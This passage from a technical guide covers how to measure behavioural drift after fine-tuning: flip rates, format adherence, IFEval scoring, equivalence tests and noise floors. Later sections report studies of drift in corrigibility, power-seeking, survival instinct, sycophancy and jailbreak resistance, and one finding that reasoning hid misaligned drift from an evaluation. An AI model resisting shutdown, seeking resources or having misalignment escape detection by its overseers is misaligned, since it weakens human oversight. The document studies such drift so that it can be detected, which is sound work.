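One result does carry over to fine-tuning, because its proof makes no assumption about how the second model was produced. If the base model's top token leads its nearest rival by δ in probability, the top token can flip only if the total variation is at least δ/2. This is because the old top token's loss and the new one's gain must add up to at least δ, and neither can exceed the total variation. For example, a token with probability 0.7 and a nearest rival at 0.2 can't lose first place unless the total variation reaches 0.25. In Felicio's data, this rule held at all 2.76 million flipped positions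 tested. The rule limits how many flips a small total variation can cause, but far fewer occurred than it allows.

The closest case to fine-tuning in that study is quantization-aware training, which trains a model further so that rounding its weights does less harm. Felicio compared three Gemma-3 models trained this way with the ordinary versions, and their ratios of flips to total variation were within 7% of those for ordinary compression, so extra training doesn't always break the relationship between the two measures. But the models all came from one family, and the training aimed to preserve behaviour under compression rather than teach a new task.

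The direction of answer changes is even less likely to carry over. Suppose a fine-tune on contract law repairs 190 of 1,000 contract questions and breaks 40. The volume is 230, the direction is 0.83 and the score rises by 15 points. On 1,000 general questions it repairs 20 and breaks 80, so the volume is 100, the direction is 0.20 and the score falls by 6 points. If KL tracked volume here too, it would be higher on the contract questions, where the fine-tune helped, than on the general ones.

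### Flips when developers update a model

Studies of updated models give more direct evidence about the answers that training breaks. *MUSCLE* (2024) found significant numbers of negative flips when developers changed a language model's architecture, training method or data. It also extends the idea to text generation, where a response can get worse without becoming wrong. Its remedy is a compatibility adapter, a small set of added weights trained to keep the new model consistent with the old one on a particular task. The adapter reduced negative flips by 40% on multiple-choice tests and 27% on summarization while preserving the gain in performance, so some of the broken answers were avoidable.

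*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes other remedies from this literature. Some researchers train the new model to imitate the old one or combine several models. Others keep the old model running and choose between the two models' answers to each question. This can preserve old answers without further training, but it requires a reliable way to tell which answer is better.

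*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measures regressions between commercial models used to judge whether a document is relevant to a search query. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched the correct grades more often than version 3.1, but it wrongly graded 5.7% of the cases that the older model had graded correctly. The figure was 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash. Both figures come from one prompt. A second prompt made the results of minor updates much less stable, so a flip rate depends on the prompt as well as the pair of models.

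These updates can involve much larger changes than a single fine-tune, so their flip rates aren't benchmarks for the flip rate to expect from a fine-tune. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* reports that, across the cases it tested, no signal reliably predicts which answers an update will break.

For a particular fine-tune, the experimenter can test these relationships directly. The teacher-forced run that produces the per-token KL also yields total variation and token flips, without running the models again. The experimenter can then generate answers from both models and count how many final answers changed. With several checkpoints from the same recipe, the experimenter can plot changed answers against KL and against total variation, separately for the new task and for general prompts. The plots should show breaks and repairs as separate points.

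## Format adherence and wider behavioural tests

Fine-tuning often changes how a model formats its responses, and a scoring program that can't find the answer usually marks the response wrong. Experimenters therefore need to measure format separately from accuracy. They also need broader behavioural tests, because fine-tuning can change behaviour unrelated to the training data.

### Checking format by program

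Most checks of format adherence need only a few lines of code, but each can go wrong in its own way.

| Requirement | What the program does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | Gives the whole response to a JSON parser | The bare number 12 is valid JSON, so it passes |
| JSON schema | Checks for the required fields and their types | A wrong value of the right type passes |
| Required sections | Searches for the headings | "Main risks" fails if the program expects "Risks" |
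| Length | Counts words, sentences or characters | The full stops in "e.g." can count as sentence endings |
| Language | Runs a language detector | Short responses and code can confuse the detector |
| Proper ending | Looks for the end token and any required closing phrase | A cut-off response passes if the program checks only for a final full stop |

The check should be as strict as the software that will use the responses. If that software removes the markers around a code block before parsing the JSON inside, the check should do the same. If the software doesn't remove them, a response with markers is a failure, even though a person could read it easily.

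### How IFEval scores responses

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a widely used test of this kind. It has 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as using no commas, answering entirely in one language, putting the whole output in JSON or ending with an exact phrase. The researchers added one to three of these instructions to each request, used a language model to remove contradictory combinations and vary the wording, and edited the results by hand. The test has 541 prompts, which contain 834 instructions according to *Online Dynamic Batching with Formal Guarantees for LLM Training* (2026).

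The prompt-level score is the share of prompts where the response follows every instruction, and the instruction-level score is the share of instructions followed across all prompts. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), a paper on choosing training data to limit drift, illustrates the difference. If a model passes a prompt with one instruction and fails all three instructions in another, it scores 1/2 at prompt level and 1/4 at instruction level. The prompt-level score is usually lower, because one missed instruction fails the whole prompt. GPT-4 scored 76.9% at prompt level and 83.6% at instruction level in the original tests.

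Those are strict scores, which apply each check to the response as written. Loose scoring checks eight versions of the response, and passes it if any version passes. These are the original and the versions made by removing the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. A model told to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" would fail the strict check if it put the sentence in bold, but pass the loose one. Loose scoring can also pass responses that it shouldn't, such as one that meets its word limit only after the first line is removed. Loose scoring raised GPT-4's prompt-level score to 79.3%.

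Comparing the strict and loose scores helps to identify the kind of drift. If a fine-tuned model starts every response with "Sure, here it is:", its strict score will fall on prompts that require JSON or a particular opening, while its loose score will barely change. A fall in both scores suggests that the model is failing to follow the instructions themselves.

IFEval doesn't check whether a response is true or useful. One of its prompts asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of 487 words, and a short response passes even if it names the wrong person. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, reports a stricter version that gives zero to any response that is incoherent, very repetitive or in the wrong language, even if it follows every explicit instruction.

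### When lost format looks like lost ability

Suppose a base model and its fine-tuned version answer the same 1,000 questions, and the scoring program marks as wrong any answer it can't parse.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the program can read | 900 | 600 |
| Right answers among them | 720 | 480 |
| Score | 72% | 48% |
| Accuracy among readable answers | 80% | 80% |

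The score is the parse rate (the share of answers the program can read) multiplied by the accuracy among readable answers. Here the parse rate fell from 90% to 60%, which accounts for the whole 24-point drop in the score. With a more flexible program, the score might not have fallen.

But the steady 80% doesn't prove that the model kept its ability, because the two figures cover different questions. For example, the fine-tuned model's 600 readable answers might all be to easy questions, of which the base model got 570 right. Accuracy on those questions would then have fallen from 95% to 80%. The base model would still score 80% on its own readable answers, because they would include 300 harder questions, of which it got only 150 right. The fine-tuned model's 400 unreadable answers could all be right or all be wrong, so its true accuracy on the full 1,000 questions is between 48% and 88%.

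The experimenter can narrow this range by comparing the models on questions where both answers are readable, then checking a sample of the others by hand. Rescoring all the responses with a more flexible program and reporting both results also helps.

A large change in format can add very little to the KL divergence. If the models sample at temperature 1, a fall in the parse rate from 90% to 60% implies an average full-sequence KL of at least 0.31 nats, by the data processing inequality. Over a 300-token response, this minimum is about 0.001 nats per token.

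In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three chat models of about 4 billion parameters on 9,600 short question–answer pairs, either from technical documents or from recent biomedical articles. The table pools the six resulting models' answers to BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The last column is for a training method that also keeps the model close to its original responses to general instructions.

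| | Before | After SFT | After SFT with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,154 | 571 | 1,143 |
| Wrong | 370 | 328 | 405 |
| Unreadable | 96 | 721 | 72 |
| Score | 71.2% | 35.2% | 70.6% |
| Accuracy among readable answers | 75.7% | 63.5% | 73.8% |

SFT lowered the score by 36 points. If accuracy among readable answers had stayed at 75.7%, the lower parse rate would still have reduced the score by 29 points. Some of the unreadable answers were probably also wrong, because the prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning and the typical response shrank from 122 words to 54. In the last column, slightly more answers are readable than before fine-tuning but slightly fewer are right, so better formatting partly offsets a small loss of accuracy.

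Whether a benchmark detects a loss of format adherence depends on how it is scored. Shi and colleagues scored MMLU by checking which answer option the model gave the highest probability, so the model never had to write a response. The average MMLU score changed by only 0.4 points, while scores on the four tests with written responses fell by an average of 35. Joshi and colleagues found a similar contrast in their study of forgetting. *SAFE-DRIFT* includes a version of MMLU that requires a written answer, so the score also depends on whether the model still gives a clean single letter.

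### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

An early dispute over whether GPT-4 had got worse was partly about format. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one test, the researchers asked the models to solve 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, told them to produce only code, and submitted the responses to the site's automatic judge.

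| Responses accepted by the judge | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| After removing non-code text | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

The June versions had started putting code-block markers, which aren't valid Python, around their answers. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a response to the first version of the paper, objected that the researchers hadn't checked whether the code inside the markers was correct. It argued that the paper showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour but not a loss of capability. The second row of the table, from a later version of the paper, supports this argument for code, because GPT-4's solutions had improved. Even so, software that ran GPT-4's responses directly would have failed far more often in June.

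The critics made a similar objection to a test of whether numbers were prime. The first version of the paper had used only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When the critics tried 500 composite numbers, GPT-4 mostly guessed "prime" in the March version and "composite" in the June version. In the paper's later version, half the numbers were composite, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the critics left out numbers with factors below 30, while the paper's later version included easy cases such as even numbers. The June model had also nearly stopped explaining its reasoning, and its average response shrank from 638 characters to 4.

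Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to put a yes or no answer in square brackets. Its answers passed the format check 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. The June version still used the brackets but had started capitalising the answer, which the check didn't allow.

Better formatting can also raise a model's score without any improvement in its ability. In a question-answering system that required a fixed response format, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In one example, the March version had found the right answer but the system couldn't parse it. OpenAI didn't disclose what had changed between the versions, so none of these results can be attributed to a particular fine-tune.

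### Evidence of format loss after fine-tuning

More recent studies compare models before and after a known fine-tune, and some show severe format loss. Shi and colleagues found that SFT lowered strict prompt-level scores on 120 IFEval prompts by an average of 44.9 points, with falls of 33 to 62 points across the six models. The typical response shrank from 190 words to 20, in line with the training answers, which averaged about 30 tokens. The original models' responses to general instructions averaged about 340 tokens.

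One prompt was to write a letter, all in lowercase, encouraging a friend to vote. The original SmolLM3 model wrote a 155-word letter in lowercase. After fine-tuning, it wrote "Please go and vote in the upcoming election", which is a single sentence rather than a letter and starts with a capital. Shorter responses don't directly explain all the failures, because the pass rate fell by 11 points for length instructions but by at least 55 points for instructions that required a particular structure or content.

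Zou (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned, but Not More Verifiable Instruction-Following*, tested a LoRA fine-tune meant to improve instruction following. The model's prompt-level IFEval score fell from 25.0% to 14.3%, while its score on a numerical test rose from 13.3% to 63.2%. Zou suggests that a more regular answer format may have helped there, but didn't check this.

The IFEval result is weak evidence because the reported scores match 7 and 4 passes out of 28 prompts, so the fall may come from only three prompts. Repeat runs with other models and settings mostly confirmed the mismatch between the two tests. But the summary score for those runs subtracts the IFEval gain from the numerical gain, so it can be high even when IFEval hasn't fallen.

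*Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that instruction following got worse in nearly all of its fine-tunes of two Llama chat models. One of the fine-tunes used LLaVA-Instruct-150K, a common dataset for teaching models to answer questions about images.

Fine-tuning doesn't always do this kind of damage. *Shorthand for Thought* (2026) fine-tuned three reasoning models with 30 to 70 billion parameters to compress their reasoning, and their prompt-level IFEval scores fell by only 0.4 to 1.5 points. These models were much larger than the ones above and had a different training goal, so we can't tell which difference explains the small drop.

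### Fifteen behaviours in four chat models

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, tested a much wider range of behaviours. They fine-tuned two Qwen and two Llama chat models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) separately on mathematics and programming, using SFT and a form of RL in which a program scores the answers. They then compared each fine-tuned model with its starting model on 15 dimensions.

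| Area | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Safety | Refusing harmful requests; resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) |
| Factuality | Truthfulness; hallucination |
| Stance stability | Keeping the same view when the wording changes; sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the evidence) |
| Social harm | Toxicity; bias and stereotyping |
| Controllability | Corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown); self-awareness; power-seeking; survival instinct; preference for short-term reward; coordination with other AI systems |
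| Instructability | Following instructions, measured with IFEval |

The controllability tests are multiple-choice questions, scored by which option the model gives a higher probability. They measure a model's answers to a questionnaire, which may differ from its behaviour in practice.

Four models and 15 dimensions give 60 results for each training method, each averaged over the mathematics and programming fine-tunes. The mean absolute change in score was 4.96 percentage points after SFT and 1.53 after RL. After SFT, individual changes ranged from −26.00 to +18.44 points. Scores improved in 28 cases, got worse in 30 and stayed the same in two, so a signed average would have hidden much of the drift. The largest changes were in safety and controllability.

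Even the 4.96-point figure understates the drift, because opposite changes cancel out when results are combined. Across the separate tests within each dimension, the average change after SFT was 8.76 points. The main results would also show a behaviour as unchanged if it rose by 6 points after mathematics training and fell by 6 after programming training.

Some of the drift grew during training. When Qwen2.5-3B learned mathematics through SFT, its IFEval score was 7.39 points below the starting model's at the first checkpoint and 11.83 points below at the last. In some runs, sycophancy worsened early and then partly recovered. The researchers conclude that stopping SFT early is unlikely to prevent drift, because much of it appears by the time the model has learned the task.

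They also compared the models' internal activations for examples with and without a given behaviour, such as refusal or power-seeking. Across checkpoints, changes in the distance between the two groups correlated with changes in the behaviour, with coefficients from 0.57 to 0.95. Checkpoints from the same run tend to be similar, so this is weaker evidence than the same correlation across independent runs would be.

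The smaller drift under RL agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that RL loses fewer existing abilities, but the training method may not explain the whole difference. SFT used a learning rate two to four times as high, and RL had a small KL penalty that SFT lacked. Joshi and colleagues found that gentler settings greatly reduced SFT's side effects. Each combination of model, method and task was also run only once, so we can't tell how much the results would vary between runs.

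### Testing whether a behaviour stayed the same

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data rule out a difference of zero. A non-significant result doesn't show that two models behave alike, because a test with very few prompts will rarely find a difference. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that the true difference is smaller than a margin chosen in advance.

Elcock and colleagues used two one-sided tests with a margin of 5 percentage points. The first test succeeds if the data rule out a fall of 5 points or more, and the second if they rule out a rise that large. The models are equivalent on a measure if both tests succeed at the 5% level, which happens when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5 points. If the interval lies entirely outside that range, it is natural to conclude that the behaviour has shifted. If it crosses either limit, the result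 is indeterminate.

Suppose that a base model passes 70% of IFEval's 541 prompts, and that we treat the two models' results as independent.

| Observed change (points) | 90% confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.6 to +4.6 | Equivalent |
| −1 | −5.6 to +3.6 | Indeterminate |
| −7.39 | −12.1 to −2.7 | Indeterminate |
| −11.83 | −16.6 to −7.1 | Shifted |

The fall of 7.39 points would be significant in an ordinary test because its interval excludes zero. The equivalence test is indeterminate, because the true fall could still be less than 5 points. A 1-point fall is also indeterminate, because the true fall could be more than 5 points. Using more prompts, or comparing the models prompt by prompt, usually narrows the intervals.

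In the actual study, the 60 results for each method were divided as follows.

| Verdict | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 32 | 47 |
| Shifted | 18 | 3 |
| Indeterminate | 10 | 10 |

All three shifts after RL were in Llama-3.1-8B. It resisted jailbreaks better and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but it hallucinated more.

A margin of 5 points can be too wide for rare behaviours. If a model complies with 1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 5% afterwards, the change is only 4 points. With enough prompts, the models would count as equivalent under the test, even though the fine-tuned model complies five times as often. A narrower margin makes more sense for rare behaviours, and the experimenter should choose it before seeing the results.

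### How a KL penalty affects behaviour

Elcock and colleagues also added a KL penalty to SFT for two of the models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. At each position, the penalty was a weight times the KL from the fine-tuned model to the starting model, KL(p||q). They compared 112 results, counting each test and training task separately.

| Penalty weight | Shifted | Equivalent | Indeterminate | Average change, ignoring sign (points) |
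|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary SFT) | 32 | 33 | 47 | 4.68 |
| 0.05 | 33 | 30 | 49 | 4.26 |
| 0.10 | 27 | 35 | 50 | 3.80 |
| 0.50 | 13 | 46 | 53 | 2.29 |

The strongest penalty cut the average change by half. This is better evidence than a correlation between KL and drift, because the researchers changed only the penalty weight and the number of training examples processed at once. The penalty also reversed some of SFT's improvements, because it pulls a model towards its starting point whether a change was good or bad. Anyone choosing a penalty weight should also check the gain on the new task.

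Shi and colleagues tested a penalty based on KL(q||p), keeping its weight at 0.25 and changing only the text on which they calculated the KL.

| Text used for the penalty | Average change in IFEval score (points) | Response length relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −44.9 | 0.11 |
| Training answers | −43.3 | 0.19 |
| Text the original model wrote without a prompt or chat template | −14.2 | 0.62 |
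| The original model's responses to general instructions | −2.6 | 0.85 |

All four versions learned about the same number of new facts. The versions in the last two rows used equal amounts of text, so the difference between them comes from the kind of text. The training answers were much shorter and covered only about a tenth as many positions, which may explain part of their poor result.

These results are another reason to measure KL on general prompts, in the usual chat template, and not only on the training data.

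The two studies differ on how much a penalty on the training text helps. It did help in the mathematics and programming study, but that study used the other direction of KL and different training data, so we can't isolate the reason they differ.

### Response length, refusals and markdown

A full set of behavioural tests takes time, but a few simple counts can show where to look first. They require only the two models' responses to the same prompts, which the experimenter may already have from measuring KL or answer agreement.

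Response length is the easiest behaviour to measure. Across 60 models trained with various methods, Shi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.77 between a model's typical response length relative to the original model's and its change in IFEval score. On questions the original model had answered correctly, the fine-tuned models failed less than 20% of the time when their response was within 25% of the original length, and much more often when it was far shorter or longer. However, length isn't a reliable substitute for accuracy. One fine-tuned model kept its original response length on mathematics problems but still lost 4.3 points.

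Comparing lengths prompt by prompt is best, because the overall median may hardly change even if half the responses double in length and the other half shrink by half. The share of responses within 25% of their original length would show the change. In the study above, among questions the original model had answered correctly, this share was 24% after ordinary SFT and 69% after SFT with replay.

Measuring refusal requires two sets of prompts, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. A model that refuses everything would look perfectly safe if tested only on the first set. In the GPT-4 comparison, GPT-4 went from directly answering 21% of sensitive questions to 5%, and from answering 97.6% of opinion-survey questions to 22.1%.

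Automatic refusal counts can be misleading. Chen and colleagues labelled the responses to sensitive questions by hand because they found automatic labelling difficult. In March, GPT-4 often explained its refusals in a paragraph, but by June it was more likely to give one short sentence. A keyword list based on one version's refusals could miss the other's. Fine-tuned models may also respond to a harmful request with incoherent text, which neither refuses nor complies and so needs its own category.

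For markdown, a program can measure the share of responses that contain headings, bullet points, bold text, tables or code blocks. It should report each element separately, because a combined count could miss a model using more headings as it stops using tables. The June version of GPT-4 added code-block markers so consistently that even a few coding prompts would probably have revealed the change.

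## Telling drift from noise

A chat model that samples its answers will often answer the same question differently a second time, so the base and fine-tuned models can disagree on many questions even if fine-tuning changed nothing. A null test measures how much of this disagreement to expect. The experimenter runs the base model twice and compares the two sets of answers by the same method used for the base and fine-tuned models. Both sets come from the same model, so any difference between them is noise.

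### How often a model agrees with itself

Suppose a model answers A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. Two independent answers match if both are A (0.64) or both are B (0.04), so the expected self-agreement is 68%. If A is the right answer, the remaining 32% of pairs count as correctness flips. In general, expected self-agreement on a question is the sum of the squared answer probabilities.

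In the earlier test with 1,000 questions, both models scored 70%, and 16% of answers flipped between right and wrong. Sampling alone could produce that result. For example, a model might always get 300 of the questions right, always get 200 wrong and get the other 500 right 80% of the time. It would score 70% on average, and two of its runs would differ on about 500 × 0.32 = 160 questions, with 80 flips in each direction.

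Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models each question ten times. At temperature 0.7, Llama-3-8B-instruct chose the same option at least nine times on only 62% of general knowledge questions, yet its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points across the ten runs. At temperature 0.3, it answered 79% of the questions that consistently. Llama 3.3 70B did so on 96% at temperature 0.7.

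Harder problems can also lower self-agreement. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct twice on 40 mathematics and programming problems at temperature 0.7. The two runs had the same outcome, right or wrong, on 31 of them (78%). A fine-tuned model that matched the base model on 30 of the 40 (75%) would therefore have shown almost no sign of drift.

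### Comparing agreement with its ceiling

The base model's self-agreement is not quite the right ceiling for agreement between two models, because fine-tuning can make answers more or less consistent. The average of the two models' self-agreements is a better one. If p_i and q_i are the two models' probabilities for answer i, then

average self-agreement − agreement between models = ½ × sum over i of (p_i − q_i)²

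The right-hand side is zero only if the two models give each answer the same probability. The table shows five possible fine-tuned versions of a base model that answers A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2.

| Fine-tuned model | Its self-agreement | Average self-agreement | Agreement with base model | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.8, B 0.2 | 68% | 68% | 68% | 0 |
| A 0.7, B 0.3 | 58% | 63% | 62% | 1 |
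| Always A | 100% | 84% | 80% | 4 |
| A 0.5, B 0.5 | 50% | 59% | 50% | 9 |
| A 0.2, B 0.8 | 68% | 68% | 32% | 36 |

In the second row, a 10-point change in the answer probabilities puts agreement only 1 point below the ceiling. In the third, the models agree more often than the base model agrees with itself, even though fine-tuning changed the answers. Agreement is therefore poor at detecting small changes spread over many questions. Comparing accuracy may detect them more easily if most of them go in the same direction.

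To estimate the shortfall, the experimenter runs both models twice on the same questions. Suppose the base model gives the same answer both times on 82% of them, the fine-tuned model does so on 86%, and the two models' answers match on 78%. The ceiling is the average of the first two figures, 84%, so the shortfall is 6 points.

### What the two runs should have in common

Greedy decoding removes sampling noise, but repeated runs can still differ because of the rounding errors described earlier. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured these differences in two models that always chose the top option from a fixed list. Restarting the server, changing the software or batch size, or switching to another version of one calculation changed between 0 and 22 of 2,400 decisions. Compressing the models to 8 bits changed 21 to 51 decisions, and to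 4 bits, 84 to 139. Restarting the server for one of the 4-bit models changed at least as many decisions as the smallest 8-bit effect. A fine-tune may change far more decisions than these sources of noise, but a light one might not.

If the experimenter tested the base model last month and the fine-tuned model today, the null test should also compare base-model runs a month apart, using the same questions and scoring method. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that repeat runs of the same deployed model differed on a median of 2.8% of items with one test and automatic judge, and 25% with another test and judge. One model's answers differed from its answers two months earlier on 33.6% of items, compared with 2.0% in the null test, so noise is unlikely to explain the change.

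A null test can also reveal software errors if it runs the same code as the real comparison. Kaplan included a method that generates text through much more complicated code but leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, apart from rounding. This check revealed two errors that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality. For a LoRA fine-tune, the experimenter could load an adapter whose weights are all zero, which runs the adapter code without changing the model.

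A judge can pass a null test perfectly and still be biased when it compares the base model with the fine-tuned one. For example, a judge that often marks short answers as evasive would give two runs of the base model the same score, but it would report drift if the fine-tuned model merely wrote shorter answers.

### The standard error of a paired comparison

When both models answer the same questions, the experimenter can compare them question by question. Each question scores −1 if fine-tuning broke the answer, +1 if fine-tuning repaired it and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores, d, is the change in accuracy. If F is the correctness flip rate and N is the number of independent questions, the standard error of d is

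SE = √( (F − d²) / N )

The standard error based on flips is a special case of the paired standard error in Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which divides the standard deviation of the per-question differences by √N. If 16% of 1,000 answers flip between right and wrong with no net change in accuracy, the standard error is √(0.16/1,000) = 0.0126, or 1.3 percentage points.

The smallest drift detectable at 80% power is 2.8 standard errors, or 3.5 points here. If the true drift were 3.5 points, 80% of such experiments would find a significant difference at the 5% level. A true drift of 2 points would be detected only about 35% of the time. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions.

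Treating the two accuracies as independent would give a standard error of 2.0 points and a smallest detectable drift of 5.7 points. Suppose fine-tuning makes 95 correct answers wrong and 65 wrong answers correct, so accuracy falls from 70% to 67%. That fall is significant at 2.4 paired standard errors, but not at 1.4 unpaired standard errors.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend an exact version of this comparison, based on McNemar's test. If fine-tuning had no net effect on accuracy, each flip would be equally likely to be a break or a repair. A split at least as uneven as 95 to 65 would then have a probability of about 2%. They developed the test for compressed models, but the calculation doesn't depend on how the second model was made.

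A non-significant result from this test means only that breaks and repairs may be in balance. In Blagojevich and Sunderland's largest test, of 31,275 questions, one compressed model lost a net six correct answers, although 436 of its answers got worse. To find out whether the number of flips is unusual, the experimenter has to compare it with the number in a null test.

### Asking each question more than once

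Averaging several answers to each question reduces the sampling noise. In the example of the model that is uncertain about 500 questions, 16% of answers flip between two runs, all because of sampling. Drawing ten answers per question from each model would reduce the standard error from 1.3 to 0.4 points, and the smallest detectable drift from 3.5 to 1.1 points.

Real fine-tunes help on some questions and hurt on others, and averaging repeated answers doesn't remove that variation. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models and found that noise in the answers was usually larger than noise from the choice of questions, so averaging answers often helps a great deal. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, a difference must be about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison, but only 2 to 4 points in a paired comparison with averaged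 answers.

If questions are plentiful, asking new ones is still better than collecting repeated answers to the same ones, for the same reason that more prompts are better when estimating KL. Repeating a fixed set of questions also can't show how the result would change with a different set.

Lowering the temperature is a worse way to reduce noise. In Miller's example, a model answers true/false questions, and its probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across questions. Its average score is 67% at temperature 1 but 75% at temperature 0, where it always gives its more probable answer. The variance between questions also becomes about five times as large.

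### Keeping paraphrases together

Many behavioural tests include several paraphrases of the same question. If fine-tuning changes how a model responds to the idea of being shut down, its answers to six paraphrases of a shutdown question may all change together, which makes them closer to one piece of evidence than to six.

If each question has m paraphrases, and the differences between the models on paraphrases of the same question have correlation ρ, the variance of the average difference is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if every paraphrase were an independent question. With six paraphrases and a correlation of 0.4, the variance triples, so 180 paraphrases of 30 questions give only as much information as 60 independent questions.

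The simplest correction is to resample whole questions, as with prompts in the KL measurement, keeping each question's paraphrases, translations and repeated answers together. In two tests that Miller analysed, this kind of correction made the standard errors of a model's score 1.9 and 3.1 times as large.

With few questions, even the corrected interval can be too narrow. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), 95% intervals from ordinary resampling contained the true value only 80% of the time in simulations with 30 yes/no scores, and 91% of the time in tests based on real evaluation data. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that the usual formula based on a normal distribution also fails with small samples. One reason is that a small sample may contain no examples of a rare behaviour, in which case every resample gives the same result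 and the interval has zero width.

### Fine-tuning with a known share of harmful advice

A null test shows how much noise a measurement has, but not whether it can detect real drift. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, also by Kaplan, tests detection by fine-tuning models to drift by different amounts. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no separate reasoning phase. Each training set had the same 6,000 medical questions, but the share with subtly harmful answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

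The main test had 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would turn down resources or access that its task didn't require, each with six paraphrases. A second set had 30 questions about whether the model would accept being stopped or modified, and a third had 35 harmful requests. Another language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, labelled the answers as aligned or not. Drift was the difference in the share of aligned answers between a fine-tuned model and a control fine-tuned only on correct medical advice.

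Every model answered every question twice at temperature 0.7. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the two sets of self-interest answers typically differed by about 3 points, but the average signed difference was 0.6. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

The smallest detectable drift on self-interest was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, 6.5 to 8 with reasoning off, and 8 to 11 for Llama. Qwen's answers varied little with reasoning on because about 95% of them were aligned, compared with about 63% for Llama, so smaller drifts could be detected. Detecting a 5-point drift in the noisier cases would take 50 to 140 questions instead of 30.

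Using a better classifier would have helped much less than adding questions. When Kaplan had the same classifier label 600 replies again, 98.5% of the labels were unchanged, and the classifier's inconsistency accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in the comparisons. But these figures leave out the effect of choosing a different classifier or different instructions. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that ignoring such choices made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in two applications. Comparing two models with the same classifier cancels some of this error, but only if the classifier makes similar mistakes on both.

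### How reasoning hid the drift

The table shows self-interest drift in percentage points. The internal reading is explained below.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Qwen, internal reading (% of full shift) | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20% | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% | −18.6 |
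| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, the Qwen model trained on 75% harmful answers seemed unchanged. With reasoning off, the same model's share of aligned answers was 30.4 points lower than that of the model trained on correct advice, with a 95% interval from 21.2 to 39.7. Turning reasoning off also exposed a difference on medical questions outside the training set, where the model trained on 75% harmful answers gave harmful advice on 2% of questions with reasoning on and 42% with reasoning off.

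The size of the drift with reasoning off is less certain than the interval suggests. Two later experiments repeated the 75% comparison and found drifts of −20.9 and −22.9 points. Both are still much larger than the drift with reasoning on.

A small amount of reasoning hid most of the drift. In one of the later experiments, allowing 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the measured drift from 20.9 to 4.7 points, although the model usually reached the limit before it finished reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots or a repeated sentence also seemed to hide some of the drift, but the effect was smaller and less certain.

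Kaplan suggests several explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also give the model's original safety training more influence over the answer. Finally, reasoning makes all the models' answers more aligned, which leaves less room for differences. This ceiling could explain part of the effect but not most of it. If the odds of an aligned answer had changed as much with reasoning on as with it off, the share of aligned answers with reasoning on would have fallen by about 12 points instead of 1.2.

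### The check against internal readings

Kaplan also measured the models' internal activations to check whether the drift was present but hidden. The method finds a direction that separates responses showing a trait, such as power-seeking, from those that don't, then measures how far fine-tuning has moved the model along it. The table gives this movement as a percentage of the shift in the model trained on 100% harmful advice.

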